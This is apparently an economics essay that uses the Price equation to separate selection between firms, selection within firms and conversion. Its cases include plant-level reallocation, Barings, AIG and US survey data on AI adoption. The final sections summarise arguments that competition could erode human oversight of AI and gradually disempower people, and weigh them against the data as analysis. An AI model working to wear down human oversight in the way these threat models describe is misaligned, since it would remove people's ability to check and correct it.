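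All of this gain comes from moving the worker, and nobody at either plant has found a better way to work. The Price equation nevertheless gives −$6,000 for selection, because the worker left the plant with the higher average, and +$7,000 for change inside the plants, mainly because the first plant's output is now averaged over fewer workers.

Applying the usual formulas to data from Chile and Colombia, Nishida and colleagues estimated that moving workers between firms contributed little to growth or even reduced it. When they instead valued each move by the worker's marginal product, meaning what one more worker adds, the contribution was positive in both countries and in Slovenia. They also tried to correct the usual formulas, with limited success.

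Petrin, White and Reiter (2011), in *The Impact of Plant-level Resource Reallocations and Technical Progress*, used a related approach for US manufacturing from 1976 to 1996. Productivity grew by an average of 2.2% a year, of which they attribute 1.7 to 2.1 percentage points to reallocation and only 0.2 to 0.6 to plants becoming technically more efficient. These estimates rely on a model of what each plant's labour and capital would add elsewhere, so they require more assumptions than the simple formulas. They also measure reallocation between plants, so they too would count a transfer between two plants of one company.

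The criticism is weaker when the trait is a practice. Output per worker changes automatically when a worker leaves, but a warehouse that sends all its orders unchecked still does so with nine workers instead of ten. If the two plants differ in a practice and each keeps its own, the Price equation correctly records the worker's move as selection and shows no conversion, though it doesn't show whether the move was worthwhile.

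### How much the plants of one firm differ

There is good evidence that plants with the same owner differ widely, which leaves room for selection within firms. Kehrig and Vincent (2019), in *Good Dispersion, Bad Dispersion*, compared the value added per dollar of capital by US manufacturing plants in the same narrow industry between 1972 and 2009. About 60% of the variance was among plants of the same firm, as was 68% of the variance in investment rates. A plant one standard deviation above its firm's average produced about twice as much from the same capital as an average plant of that firm.

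Differences in products do not seem to explain this. In industries that make nearly identical goods, such as cement, sugar and plywood, differences within firms still accounted for 56% of the variance in returns to capital.

F, the between-firm share of variance in the Price equation, is about 0.4 for returns to capital. If growth responded equally strongly to returns within and between firms, selection within firms would therefore move the average about one and a half times as far as selection between them. That is a big assumption, because headquarters and markets may respond very differently to the same difference in returns.

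Kehrig and Vincent argue that differences in returns between plants need not be a sign of waste. Economists usually read them that way because moving capital from plants with low returns to plants with high ones should raise output. Suppose a firm has two identical plants, each with $10 million to invest, and expanding either one costs $12 million in disruption, on top of the capital itself. Neither plant can afford to expand alone. If the firm pools the money, it can cover the disruption at one plant and add $8 million of capital there. Output rises, but the plants now earn different returns.

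To estimate how much this matters, Kehrig and Vincent simulated two economies, one where firms can pool their plants' money and one where each plant must rely on its own. Pooling raised the capital stock by about 4%, output by about 3%, and the variance of returns to capital by 32%. They conclude that about a quarter of the variance in US manufacturing is "good" in this sense. The rest could include a lot of waste.

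In the later version of *Good Dispersion, Bad Dispersion*, Kehrig and Vincent (2025) emphasise that firms stagger their investment, so their plants take turns expanding. This limits what we can infer about practices from the 60% figure. If a plant's returns are low only because it has just expanded, and another of the firm's plants will expand next, the difference between them will not last long enough to favour one plant's methods over the other's. Differences in practice would have to last longer for selection within firms to have much effect.

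Giroud and colleagues, in *Managing Resource (Mis)allocation*, are more inclined to blame managers. They estimate that equalising the returns to capital and labour across all US manufacturing plants would raise productivity by 42%, with about 30% of the gain coming from moving resources within firms. Single-plant firms have no other plants to move resources to, so the within-firm share is higher among multi-plant firms alone, at about 50%. Most of the misallocation is between plants in the same sector, rather than between a firm's different lines of business.

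In their model, plant managers lobby for bigger budgets, and some are better at it than others. They find that firms with larger internal distortions have lower profits and market values, which supports the model. Errors in the data alone are unlikely to explain this pattern, but firms short of cash might both stagger their investment and earn less. They also find that a plant gets more resources when a new airline route shortens the trip from headquarters, but the shorter trip may also have made the plant a better investment.

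The 30% measures gains that firms have not made, not the share of change that happens within firms. The figure would be zero if every firm already divided its resources perfectly, even if firms had moved a lot of resources to get there.

The most relevant study of practices themselves, Nicholas Bloom and colleagues' *What Drives Differences in Management Practices?* (2019), found that about 40% of the variation in US plants' management practices lies among plants of the same firm. That would make F about 0.6 and leave considerable variation for selection to act on both within and between firms. The figure covers practices such as setting targets and monitoring performance. A practice that depends on one company-wide computer system would probably vary less within firms, and one that each shift supervisor decides might vary more.

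### What a full split would need

None of these studies divides the spread of a practice into selection between firms, selection within firms and conversion. The British database already contains much of the data needed to do this for productivity. It has separate numbers for each plant and its owner, and when a company buys a plant, only the owner's number changes. Researchers could compare each plant's productivity with its firm's average, at least for plants large enough to have completed the full census form.

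For a practice, researchers would also need to know how each plant worked at the start and end of the period. Giroud and colleagues link plant records to a government survey of management practices, so the two kinds of data can be combined. Repeating the survey at the same plants would show whether they had changed their practices, which is conversion. Without the second survey, researchers would have to assume that plants kept their practices, and could estimate selection but not conversion.

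Sales of plants between firms need special treatment. In the earlier example of two retailers with two warehouses each, only North sends its orders unchecked. If the rival buys North and nothing else changes, unchecked ordering still covers 25% of the truckloads. But the nested equation gives −12.5 percentage points for selection between firms, because the retailer with more of the practice shrank, and +12.5 points for selection within firms, because the practice became more common inside the rival. Assigning every warehouse to its original owner for the whole period makes both terms zero, but any later growth of North under its new owner would then need its own category.

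Relocations raise the earlier problem of what counts as the same unit. In the British data, a plant that closes for a year and reopens elsewhere gets a new number, even if the same people do the same work. Records of where the staff went would help identify such cases.

Even with complete plant records, selection among teams inside a plant would still count as conversion, because only the company's own budget and staffing records could show that one team gained money or staff that another lost.

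## Practices that win inside a firm and harm it

A practice can spread inside a firm while harming the firm. In the earlier model, this happens when autonomous units outgrow their neighbours but firms with more autonomous units shrink. Donald Campbell, the psychologist who coined the term "vicarious selection", thought such conflicts were normal in business, and titled his chapter in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Organizations* (1994) "How Individual and Face-to-Face-Group Selection Undermine Firm Selection in Organizational Evolution".

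### Campbell's argument

Businesses start up and go bankrupt at a high rate, but competition would weed out bad methods only under further conditions, which *Selection of Organization at the Social Level* (Heylighen and Campbell, 1995) lists in its summary of the chapter. Many firms would have to compete in the same market, with few people moving between them. When executives did move, the new employer would have to hire them for their old company's results, not their personal reputation.

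That last condition often fails in real careers. An executive who introduces a bold change becomes known for it, and another company usually makes an offer before anyone knows whether the change worked. Campbell similarly expects internal figures to lose their validity once people believe they affect personnel decisions. Managers judged by the share price put off maintenance. Takeovers paid for with borrowed money add another problem, because an effective firm can then fail under debt unrelated to how it works.

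Campbell also worries about loyalty among people who work in the same room, who tend to treat customers, teams in other divisions and managers in other buildings as outsiders. Heylighen and Campbell think this can reduce the output of the whole firm. But they point out that most discoveries of scientific fraud come from people in the same laboratory monitoring one another, even though colleagues often ostracise those who speak up. A close team can therefore hide a harmful practice or expose it.

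The underlying theory comes from biology. Campbell and Heylighen explain in *Human society*, on the Principia Cybernetica Web, that humans keep competing with the people they cooperate with, unlike sterile worker ants, which cannot compete with each other to reproduce. David Sloan Wilson states the general principle in *Williams' Rule and Its Relevance for Positive Change Efforts*, which is that a social system can become well adapted as a whole only if selection among systems is strong enough to counteract disruptive selection inside them.

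Campbell infers that selection between firms is often too weak to produce efficient ones. The mechanisms are plausible, but Heylighen and Campbell give no figures for how often executives leave before their results are known, or for how much output a firm loses to team loyalty. They suggest, also without measurements, that Japanese companies may do better because they encourage loyalty to the firm and hold whole assembly-line groups responsible for defects. A manager's promotion is not by itself selection within firms in the sense of the Price equation, because it changes the mix of practices only if the manager takes the practice along or gets a bigger budget for the units that use it.

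### Darwin's invisible hand

Johnson, Price and Van Vugt (2013), in *Darwin's invisible hand*, use the same theory but are more hopeful. They argue that because firms are groups, Darwinian competition between them should favour people who put the group before themselves. This contradicts a popular defence of markets, which holds that such competition rewards self-interest. They resolve the contradiction by letting selection act on both individuals and groups. In their view, people mostly pursue their own interests but also have evolved traits that can align those interests with the firm's.

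In a *New Scientist* article that Evonomics republished, Mark van Vugt predicts that workers will be more committed, miss fewer days and leave less often where selection between firms is severe. Where it is weak, he expects more absenteeism and, at the extreme, more fraud and theft. But in extreme cases, severe competition also leads firms to poach each other's staff and mislead customers or regulators. Strong selection between firms would therefore protect only the firms, and might make things worse for everyone who deals with them.

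These predictions don't prove the role of selection. Prosocial World's *Darwin's Invisible Hand* (2013), a summary of the paper, explains that the theory assumes cooperative strategies benefited individuals among our ancestors. If so, competition between today's firms brings out a cooperative disposition that workers already have, which would be conversion rather than selection. Workers in a struggling firm might also turn up more reliably because they fear losing their jobs, which would fit the predictions equally well.

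Johnson and colleagues disagree with Campbell mostly about how far loyalty extends. Campbell expects it to stop at the team unless the firm works hard to extend it, while they see plenty of common ground between employees and firms.

### How a harmful practice wins resources

A practice can win resources inside a firm because its benefits show up long before its costs. Suppose the North warehouse saves $2 million a year by dropping its checks, but each year there is a 2% chance that a contaminated shipment gets through and costs the retailer $200 million. The expected cost is $4 million a year, so the retailer loses an average of $2 million a year. But there is a 90% chance that nothing goes wrong for five years, in which case North will have saved $10 million. A manager who stays for three years has a 94% chance of leaving with a clean record.

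Head office sees that a warehouse beats its budget every year, so it sends that warehouse more volume. If ten warehouses drop their checks and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in five years rises to 64%. The retailer bears the loss, since the most any one warehouse can lose is its own budget and jobs.

Customers and investors have the same difficulty as head office. A retailer with one unchecked warehouse has a nine in ten chance of being more profitable than an otherwise identical rival for five years in a row. Selection between firms can therefore also favour the practice until something goes wrong.

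Units can also gain at each other's expense. Heylighen and Campbell call a situation "competitive" if one member's gain equals the others' loss, and "super-competitive" if the others lose more. The ten-unit firm described earlier is super-competitive, because a unit that becomes autonomous gains 0.25 while the other nine lose 0.45 in total. Nobody in that firm has to intend harm, but with a fixed budget a warehouse can also gain by making another look bad, for instance by passing its most difficult orders to the other warehouse or keeping a useful method to itself. Lobbying head office is a milder version that takes up managers' time without adding to output.

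One experiment gives some evidence that rivalry inside a group makes people behave worse toward each other. In *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, Liu, Lin and Xin (2014) had acquaintances play an investment game, in which one player entrusts money to another, who decides how much to give back. Players competing with members of their own group were less trustworthy than players competing with other groups or not competing at all. However, both kinds of competition made players more willing to entrust money. The game also gave players no way to sabotage anyone, so it bears on only part of the mechanism.

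Finally, units can inflate the figures that decide their budgets. *Evolutionary Processes and Organizational Adaptation* notes that a firm receives actual profits and losses, whereas the people in it generally receive only what its accounting and incentive systems give them. Suppose each point on a performance score brings a warehouse 1% more growth. If North works ten points better than South, but South inflates its score by fifteen points, South grows by 15% and North by 10%. South's worse method gains ground even though head office has followed its rule exactly.

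### Barings' Singapore office

Barings, a London merchant bank more than 230 years old, collapsed in February 1995. The official British account is the Board of Banking Supervision's *Report into the collapse of Barings Bank* (1995), whose findings appear in the Reserve Bank of Australia's *Implications of the Barings Collapse for Bank Supervisors* (1995).

Nick Leeson, who ran the bank's futures company in Singapore, had permission to exploit small price differences between the exchanges in Singapore and Osaka. The risk was low because a loss on one exchange is matched by a gain on the other. But for two and a half years, Leeson also made unauthorized bets on the direction of Japanese share and bond prices and hid the losses in secret accounts.

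Barings' Singapore office reported trading profits of about £54 million from January 1993 onward, according to the Institute of Internal Auditors Australia, and at times these made up as much as a fifth of the bank's published profits. Managers acknowledged at one point that more than 60% of Barings' worldwide derivatives revenue came from Leeson's supposedly low-risk trades, but they did not ask how such safe trades could earn so much.

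Managers in London sent the Singapore office all the money it asked for and set no limit. Just before the collapse, this funding had reached twice the whole group's capital. Exchanges require traders to deposit more cash as their losses grow, so Leeson needed more money as he lost more. The managers thought the office was profitable and didn't recognize its need for funds as a sign of losses.

The most important missing check was a separate back office, where other staff would have confirmed and recorded the trades. Leeson controlled both the trading and the records. He also reported to several managers through different lines, and none took final responsibility for supervising him. An internal audit in August 1994 identified many of the weaknesses, but management acted on its recommendations too slowly or not at all.

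At the end of 1994, the hidden losses were a little over £200 million and Barings had about £350 million of capital, so it might have survived if it had discovered them then. Its draft accounts instead showed a profit of £102 million, after setting aside the same amount for bonuses. By 27 February the losses had reached £827 million, and closing the remaining positions brought them to £927 million, about a quarter of which came from a single day.

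Barings is a good example of a firm rewarding a number that one of its units could inflate. It is a weaker example of one practice outcompeting another, because much of the money sent to the Singapore office covered losses instead of funding expansion, and the inquiry did not compare that office's growth with that of offices where different people traded and kept the records.

Management's ignorance is also in dispute. According to The Independent, Singapore's inspectors found it implausible that senior managers had believed the trading was both nearly riskless and very profitable. The South China Morning Post reported that the inspectors also accused senior executives of hindering an investigation into a discrepancy that the external auditors had found. If the inspectors were right, a better measure of profit might not have saved the bank, because some of its managers didn't want to investigate.

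### AIG Financial Products

AIG Financial Products, a subsidiary of the US insurer American International Group (AIG), sold credit default swaps and didn't need secret accounts to do it. These contracts work much like insurance against bonds or packages of loans losing value through default. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up, found that the amount AIG protected this way grew from $20 billion in 2002 to $211 billion in 2005 and $533 billion in 2007.

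As long as few borrowers defaulted, the fees looked like almost pure profit. The unit's total revenue rose from $737 million in 1999 to $3.26 billion in 2005, and its share of AIG's operating income rose from 4.2% to 17.5%, as Gretchen Morgenson reported in the *New York Times* in September 2008.

AIG mainly gave the unit the use of its name. It guaranteed the unit's contracts and had the highest possible credit rating until March 2005, so buyers generally did not ask for collateral when they signed. The unit did not set aside reserves against the swaps, although insurers must do so for ordinary policies, and it hedged very little of the risk. The commission concluded that AIG failed mainly because of these omissions.

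Many of the contracts required AIG to hand over cash if the protected securities lost market value or if AIG's own rating fell. Several top executives, including the chief risk officer, told the commission they had not known about these terms until buyers began demanding cash in the summer of 2007. That autumn, an accountant AIG had hired to improve the unit's controls resigned after Joseph Cassano, who ran the unit, kept him out of valuing the swaps.

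Around the start of 2006, before the losses appeared, the unit had decided to stop insuring new packages of subprime mortgages, but its old contracts were still in force. AIG recorded losses on the swaps of $11.5 billion for 2007 and $28.6 billion for 2008. Its total loss for 2008 was $99.3 billion, and the US government took almost 80% of the company and committed up to $182 billion to supporting it.

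Another part of AIG also contributed to the losses. It had lent out securities that belonged to AIG's life insurers and invested much of the cash in mortgage bonds, losing about $21 billion. The rescue also weakened selection between firms, since AIG's shareholders lost most of their stake but its other businesses carried on. In a purely private market, sound units might have failed along with the harmful one.

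### Why two failures are not a sample

Investigators studied Barings and AIG because something had gone badly wrong there. To find out how common the pattern is, one would also need to study firms where a lightly supervised unit grew quickly without causing trouble, and strictly supervised firms that failed anyway. Suppose 20 of 1,000 firms with a fast-growing, lightly supervised unit collapse, and so do 20 of 1,000 strictly supervised firms. Light supervision would then have made no difference to the failure rate, even though the inquiries into the first 20 collapses could all resemble the report on Barings.

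Barings and AIG are good evidence that a firm can keep supporting a dangerous unit because its results look good, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens, in banks or elsewhere. After a collapse, an audit warning that managers ignored looks decisive, but other banks may have ignored similar warnings without harm. Barings and AIG were also financial firms, where a single unit can sign contracts that endanger the whole company within months. A badly run warehouse or factory can seldom do that much damage, so similar practices in other industries may cause smaller losses that nobody investigates.

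### Competition between firms and trust among workers

There is also evidence that competition between firms makes people more cooperative. *The origins of human prosociality* (Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele, 2018) combines survey data with a laboratory experiment. In the surveys, people whose firms faced more competition were more trusting, trust rose in US states where competition increased, and workers who moved to more competitive industries became more trusting. In the experiment, people became more trusting when they were placed in groups that faced more competition.

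The first result could arise simply because trusting people choose to work in competitive firms. Following the same workers from one industry to another reduces this problem by comparing each person with their earlier self. The comparison between states also helps, because it uses changes in banking rules that affected competition among local firms but that workers had not chosen. Only the experiment assigned competition at random.

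The experiment used a public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to keep and how much to put in a common pool. The pool grows and the players share it equally, so each of them does best if the others pay in. In the competitive version, players received their shares only if their group's pool was at least as large as that of another randomly chosen group. Players in this version contributed more in every round, and their contributions did not decline over time. They also expressed more trust in people generally in a survey afterwards.

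Self-interest alone might explain the larger contributions. In an invented example, two players have $10 each, the pool grows by half, and the rival group's pool is $15. One player puts in all $10. Without competition, the other player ends up with $17.50 by contributing nothing and $16.25 by contributing $5. With competition, contributing nothing means the group loses and the player keeps only the original $10, while contributing $5 still gives $16.25. A perfectly selfish player may therefore contribute more when groups compete.

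The answers about trust are harder to explain in this way. Even so, in a passage reprinted in *Does Competition Increases Trust?* (2022), Francois and colleagues admit they think it implausible that a short laboratory session would change people permanently, though they suggest that years of competition at work might have a more lasting effect. CIFAR's *More competition leads to increased cooperation* (2018) adds that none of the top ten firms on a *Forbes* list of good employers had a monopoly, but this is weak evidence because hardly any firm has one.

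More trust does not necessarily reduce harmful practices, either. Barings' managers trusted Leeson far too much, and a colleague who trusted him less might have saved the bank. Workers who trust each other may share information and work harder for the firm, but they may also stop checking each other's work. The study measured only trust and contributions to a common pool, so it does not show whether competition between firms makes a unit less likely to take risks at the firm's expense.

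The results also do not distinguish selection from conversion. Competition may have driven firms with distrustful workers out of business, or workers may have become more trusting in their existing firms. The laboratory result and the results for people who changed industries are evidence for conversion, because the same individuals changed.

### Do firms die often enough?

A sceptic can object that firms die too rarely, and copy one another too freely, for selection between them to protect cooperative traits. Most organisations do die within a few decades; *Organizational Ambidexterity* reports that only a tiny fraction reach the age of 40. But these deaths remove a harmful practice only to the extent that firms with the practice die more often than firms without it, and that difference may be small.

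Suppose half of the firms in an industry use a practice that raises their yearly chance of closing from 5% to 6%. All the firms are the same size, and no new ones enter. After ten years, more than 40% of the firms have closed, yet the share of survivors using the practice has fallen only from 50% to 47%. If 3% of the surviving firms without the practice also adopt it each year because it looks profitable, 61% of the survivors use it after ten years, even though it still makes them more likely to close.

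Firms also grow and shrink without closing, so counting closures can understate the selection between them. A retailer with empty shelves may lose half its customers and still be in business. Such losses select against practices whose harm customers notice early, but not against those whose risk stays hidden until the firm collapses.

van den Bergh and Gowdy (2009), in *A group selection perspective on economic behavior, institutions and organizations*, are more favourable to selection between groups. Their working definition is that groups survive and reproduce at different rates, so that successful groups replace those that are poorly adapted. They accept that firms can count as groups, and they think cultural group selection, which acts on norms and institutions, matters more for present-day economies than the genetic kind. Like Johnson and colleagues, they want economists to study what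 happens within and between groups together.

A trait can lose ground inside every group and still spread overall, as altruism can. Selection between firms could therefore protect a cooperative practice, but this doesn't show that it is strong enough to do so in any real industry. Selection between firms also requires firms to differ, and copying makes them more alike. Copying therefore tends to lower F in the earlier condition, b > h·F, which makes it easier for a harmful practice to spread.

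However, some theorists count copying as a form of cultural group selection rather than an obstacle to it. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the biologist Peter Richerson argue that people in less cooperative groups will imitate people in more cooperative groups, because cooperation makes those people better off. Beneficial norms can then spread quickly without any group dying out. Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, objects that it is unclear at what level selection acts when individuals simply copy successful individuals.

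Part of this dispute is about words, since a firm that copies its rival has adopted the rival's practice whatever we call the process. The rest depends on what the copying firm can see. If a warehouse's unchecked orders leave shelves empty within a week, other retailers can avoid the practice without waiting for anyone to go bankrupt. But an insurer that looked at AIG in 2005 would have seen years of rising income from swaps and no large losses, so copying the most successful firm would have spread the harmful practice.

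## Whether AI use is spreading by firm turnover or inside existing firms

Some writers on AI risk expect competition between firms to remove people from most work. They argue that firms that keep human oversight will pay more and act more slowly than rivals that leave the work to AI, so they will lose business and eventually disappear. This would be selection between firms, and surveys of AI use allow a rough check on how strong it has been so far.

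### The claim that competition removes human involvement

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could gradually lose control of the economy, culture and government without any AI system seizing power. They expect companies with strict human oversight to fall behind those that give AI substantial control, perhaps until they can no longer compete. They also expect decision-makers at all levels to feel pressure to reduce human involvement, and write that those who resist "will eventually be displaced by those who do not". Investors add to the pressure by favouring companies that can grow without hiring.

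Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, tells a similar story, in which companies that resist the trend "will simply be outcompeted". But the story also includes conversion within existing firms. People check the AI's work carefully at first, and companies drop the checks after months or years in which nothing needed correcting. Companies with less capable AI designs copy better ones. Hendrycks cites the Price equation to show that natural selection can apply to AI, but does not use it to separate competition between firms from conversion within them. His population also consists mainly of AI agents, and an AI design can spread through copying without any firm growing or closing.

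Competition could therefore reduce oversight either by removing the firms that keep it or by frightening them into giving it up. If every retailer stops checking its orders for fear of cheaper rivals, competition has caused the change, but the Price equation counts it all as conversion because no retailer has gained on another. Weak selection between firms would count against the specific prediction that firms with oversight die out and others take their place, but it would not refute the broader idea that competition erodes oversight. The difference matters because a firm that has converted may still employ people who know how to check the work, at least for a while, and could go back to checking it.

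### How many firms use AI

The best American figures come from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which the US Census Bureau sends to about 1.2 million employers. The Bureau divides the employers into six groups and surveys each group every twelve weeks for a year. From November 2025 to February 2026, it added detailed questions about AI. About 117,000 businesses responded, or roughly 10%.

In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) estimate from these answers that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function, such as marketing or finance. Weighting firms by number of employees raises the figure to 32%, because large firms use AI more. Among very large firms in information, professional services and finance, it is between 50% and 60%.

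The Bureau asked about 15 business functions, and 57% of the firms that used AI did so in three or fewer. The most common uses were in sales and marketing (52% of users), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). Distribution, production and sourcing were among the least common, so the retailer whose software reorders stock without a clerk's approval would be unusual.

Bonney and colleagues also found that both managers and workers bring AI into firms. Workers used it for their own tasks in 23% of firms, a larger share than reported using it in a business function. In some firms workers used AI although the firm had not formally adopted it, while other firms had adopted it but their workers did not use it for their tasks.

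Use has grown since then. The table gives some of the Bureau's two-week results for all US employers, compiled in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

| Two weeks ending | Firms using AI |
|---|---|
| 16 November 2025 | 17.3% |
| 25 January 2026 | 18.9% |
| 3 May 2026 | 19.5% |
| 26 July 2026 | 21.8% |
| 4 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| 1 November 2026 (new wording) | 25.0% |

The last row comes after a wording change described in Willison (2026), *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. An executive order led the Bureau to replace "Artificial Intelligence" in its question with "Super Intelligence", though the question still mentions the old term, and the answers barely changed. An earlier change, in November 2025, had a much larger effect. Until then the Bureau had asked whether firms used AI "in producing goods or services", and about 10% said yes. When it asked about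 any business function instead, the figure rose to about 18%. Comparing figures from before and after that date would therefore make the change in wording look like growth in AI use.

### Why other surveys give much higher figures

In other surveys from the same months, reported AI use was two to four times the Census figure. Allen (2026) compares two of them with the Census survey in a Federal Reserve note, *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*. Individual workers answer the Real-Time Population Survey, and senior executives answer the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty.

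| What is counted | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Firms using AI (Census) | December 2025 | 18% |
| The same, weighted by employment | November 2025 – January 2026 | 32% |
| Workers using generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% |
| Workers whose firm uses AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% |

Allen thinks the differences come mainly from who or what each survey counts. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms but employ 56% of workers, and they use AI the most. A survey that counts every firm equally mostly measures small businesses.

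Weighting cannot be the whole explanation, because it raises the Census figure only to 32%, far below 78%. The wording probably matters a lot. The Census Bureau asks about the previous two weeks. The executives choose from a list of technologies that includes robotics and machine learning for processing data, which may remind them of systems they would not otherwise think of as AI. Executives may also know more than whoever fills in the Census form, where 10% to 11% of respondents answer that they don't know. But they may feel pressure to report that their company is keeping up.

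More than half of the businesses in data from the payments company Ramp paid for an AI product in September 2026, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026). Ramp's customers may not be typical, and its data leave out free tools and AI features built into other software.

Estimates of AI use differ more between surveys than they have changed within any one survey in a year, so measuring how fast AI is spreading requires comparing results from one survey with the same wording. The Census survey kept its wording the same from November 2025 to early October 2026. Over those 46 weeks, reported AI use rose 7.3 percentage points, or about eight points a year.

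### What faster growth could contribute

If firms either use AI or don't, the between-firm term of the Price equation depends on only two numbers, the share of users, p, and the gap between their growth and that of nonusers, g. Before dividing by the average growth factor, the term is

g × p × (1 − p)

With p at 18% and users growing two percentage points a year faster than nonusers, this gives 0.02 × 0.18 × 0.82, or about 0.3 points a year, less than a twentieth of the observed rise. The table shows the results for larger growth gaps if nonusers stay the same size, no firm changes its practice, and the gap never closes.

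| Growth gap per year | First-year rise from 18% of firms | First-year rise from 32% of employment | Years for 18% to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 0.3 points | 0.4 points | 77 |
| 5 points | 0.7 | 1.1 | 31 |
| 10 points | 1.4 | 2.1 | 16 |
| 20 points | 2.8 | 4.1 | 8 |
| 50 points | 6.8 | 9.4 | 4 |

A firm that doubles its staff still counts as one firm, so its growth cannot change the percentage of firms that use AI. The gap in the second column therefore has to come from users closing less often or opening more often, while the gap in the third column can also come from users hiring more people.

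Far too few firms closed for closures alone to have produced the observed rise. More than a third of the firms that didn't use AI in November 2025 would have had to close by the following October, while every firm that used AI survived.

British figures support the same conclusion. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed almost 6,000 executives in four countries, including those in the Atlanta Fed's survey. In the UK, where they had asked the same questions earlier, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% in about nine months. A two-point growth gap between firms that use AI and firms that don't would have added about 0.4 points in that time.

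Two points may well be too high an estimate of the growth that AI itself causes. Over 90% of the executives reported that AI had no effect on employment in the previous three years, and 89% reported none on productivity. They expected AI to raise output by about 0.8% in total over the next three years. If all of that increase went to the three-quarters of firms that expected to be using AI, their output would grow about 0.4 points a year faster than that of nonusers.

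The gap in the equation can be larger than this because it includes growth with other causes. Yotzov and colleagues found that firms using AI tend to be larger and more productive, and tended to have faster productivity growth in 2025. Bonney and colleagues found that firms with better commercial performance use AI more broadly. If good management explains both the growth and the AI use, the growth still counts as selection in favour of AI. Measuring the true gap would require following users and nonusers of similar size in the same industry.

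Measuring firms' growth by their staff can also hide selection. The executives expected AI to reduce employment by 0.7% over three years while raising output. If a firm uses AI to serve more customers with fewer people, it gains market share but loses share of employment, so in an employment-weighted figure its growth would look like selection against AI. So far the effect on staff seems small in either direction. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) quotes Census answers in which 2.3% of firms said AI had increased their total employment in the previous six months, 2.0% said it had reduced it, and 95.7% reported no change.

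Selection could still become stronger later. Kulveit and Hendrycks are writing about AI systems that do most work better than people, and such systems could produce much larger differences between firms. With a steady gap of 20 percentage points a year, users would go from 18% to half of all firms in about eight years even if no existing firm adopted AI. But nonusers could copy them during those years, and at the current rate of adoption most would do so well before they closed.

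### New firms and closures

Entry could matter more than differences in growth, because a new firm can be built around AI from its first day. Suppose that a tenth of all firms close each year and the same number open. (This is a round number for illustration, not a measured rate.) The change in the share of firms using AI is then

0.1 × (share of new firms using AI − share of closing firms using AI)

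If 30% of the new firms use AI and 15% of the closing ones did, turnover adds 1.5 points a year, five times as much as the two-point growth gap adds. For turnover to add eight points, the difference in AI use between new and closing firms would have to be about 80 percentage points, for example if 90% of new firms used AI and 10% of closing firms did.

New firms probably use AI more than old ones, but there is no sign of a difference that large. Allen cites research showing that younger firms are active users and that the number of new AI-related businesses jumped in 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT. But a company founded to sell AI software does not necessarily use AI for its own accounts or customer service. Allen also points out that younger firms tend to be small and that the published data don't allow a detailed breakdown by both age and size.

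According to the Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), AI use grew between December 2025 and May 2026 among firms with at least 20 employees but did not change significantly among smaller ones. This is some evidence against a wave of new AI firms, at least in early 2026, because new firms usually start small and a wave of them should first raise AI use among small firms.

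Small firms caught up somewhat after that. By early October, 23.3% of firms with one to four employees used AI, according to Willison's average of six consecutive surveys. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms, so most of the rise in the overall percentage must have happened among them. Many small firms open and close each year, so turnover could account for more of the change among them.

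Firm turnover can hardly explain the rise in AI use among large firms, from around 30% in February to 40.7% in October, because few companies reach 250 employees, or stop having that many, within eight months. Large firms employ more than half of US workers, so most of the people whose employer adopted AI during this period probably work for a firm that already existed.

Firms' plans also suggest that most of the increase in AI use came from existing firms. The Census Bureau asks existing businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months. At the end of 2025, over 20% expected to be using it, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's account of a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis. The match doesn't prove that the firms that planned to use AI were the ones that did, and forecasts from 2023 were less accurate. But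 if new firms had caused most of the increase, the share of firms using AI should have risen well above the share that existing firms' plans implied.

The Census survey covers only businesses with employees, so it leaves out new companies run by a founder working alone with AI agents. Such companies could win customers from larger firms without appearing in the percentage of firms that use AI, and they would not count in averages weighted by employment.

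The Census Bureau could measure turnover more directly with data it already has. Because it surveys the same firm several times in a year, it could count how many firms changed their answer about using AI from no to yes. It could also match the sample to closure records to see whether nonusers were more likely to close.

### Moving resources or changing practices

If turnover explains only a small part of the rise, the rest happened inside existing firms. That change could be selection within firms, conversion, or both, and none of these surveys separates them.

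Conversion is the more likely explanation for the percentage of firms using AI. A firm that starts using AI for the first time had no AI-using team to shift resources to, so either an existing team changed how it works or the firm opened or bought a new one. Bonney and colleagues describe two channels: management introduces AI, or workers begin using it themselves. Both are forms of conversion as long as no budgets move.

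Once a firm has first answered yes when asked whether it uses AI, its later answers give no information about spread through firm turnover or inside existing firms. A firm answers yes whether one of its ten teams uses AI or all ten do. The share of work done with AI is more important, and it can grow by both routes.

Suppose a company has 50 people in marketing, who use AI for all their work, and 50 in customer support, who don't use it at all. AI is used for half the company's work. If the company moves ten jobs from support to marketing, the share rises to 60%. It also rises to 60% if nobody moves and the support team starts using AI for a fifth of its work. The first change is selection within the firm and the second is conversion, but a survey of the company's overall AI use would show 60% in both cases.

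Worker surveys can now measure the share of work hours spent using AI, but they do not follow teams. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) ask workers about their AI use for the ten most important tasks in their occupation. In early 2026, 43% of US workers used AI on the job, and they spent 5.2% of all US work hours using it, according to figures from St. Louis Fed economists reported by TechInformed. If the share of hours rises, these data alone cannot show whether workers have changed their habits or firms have enlarged the teams that already used AI.

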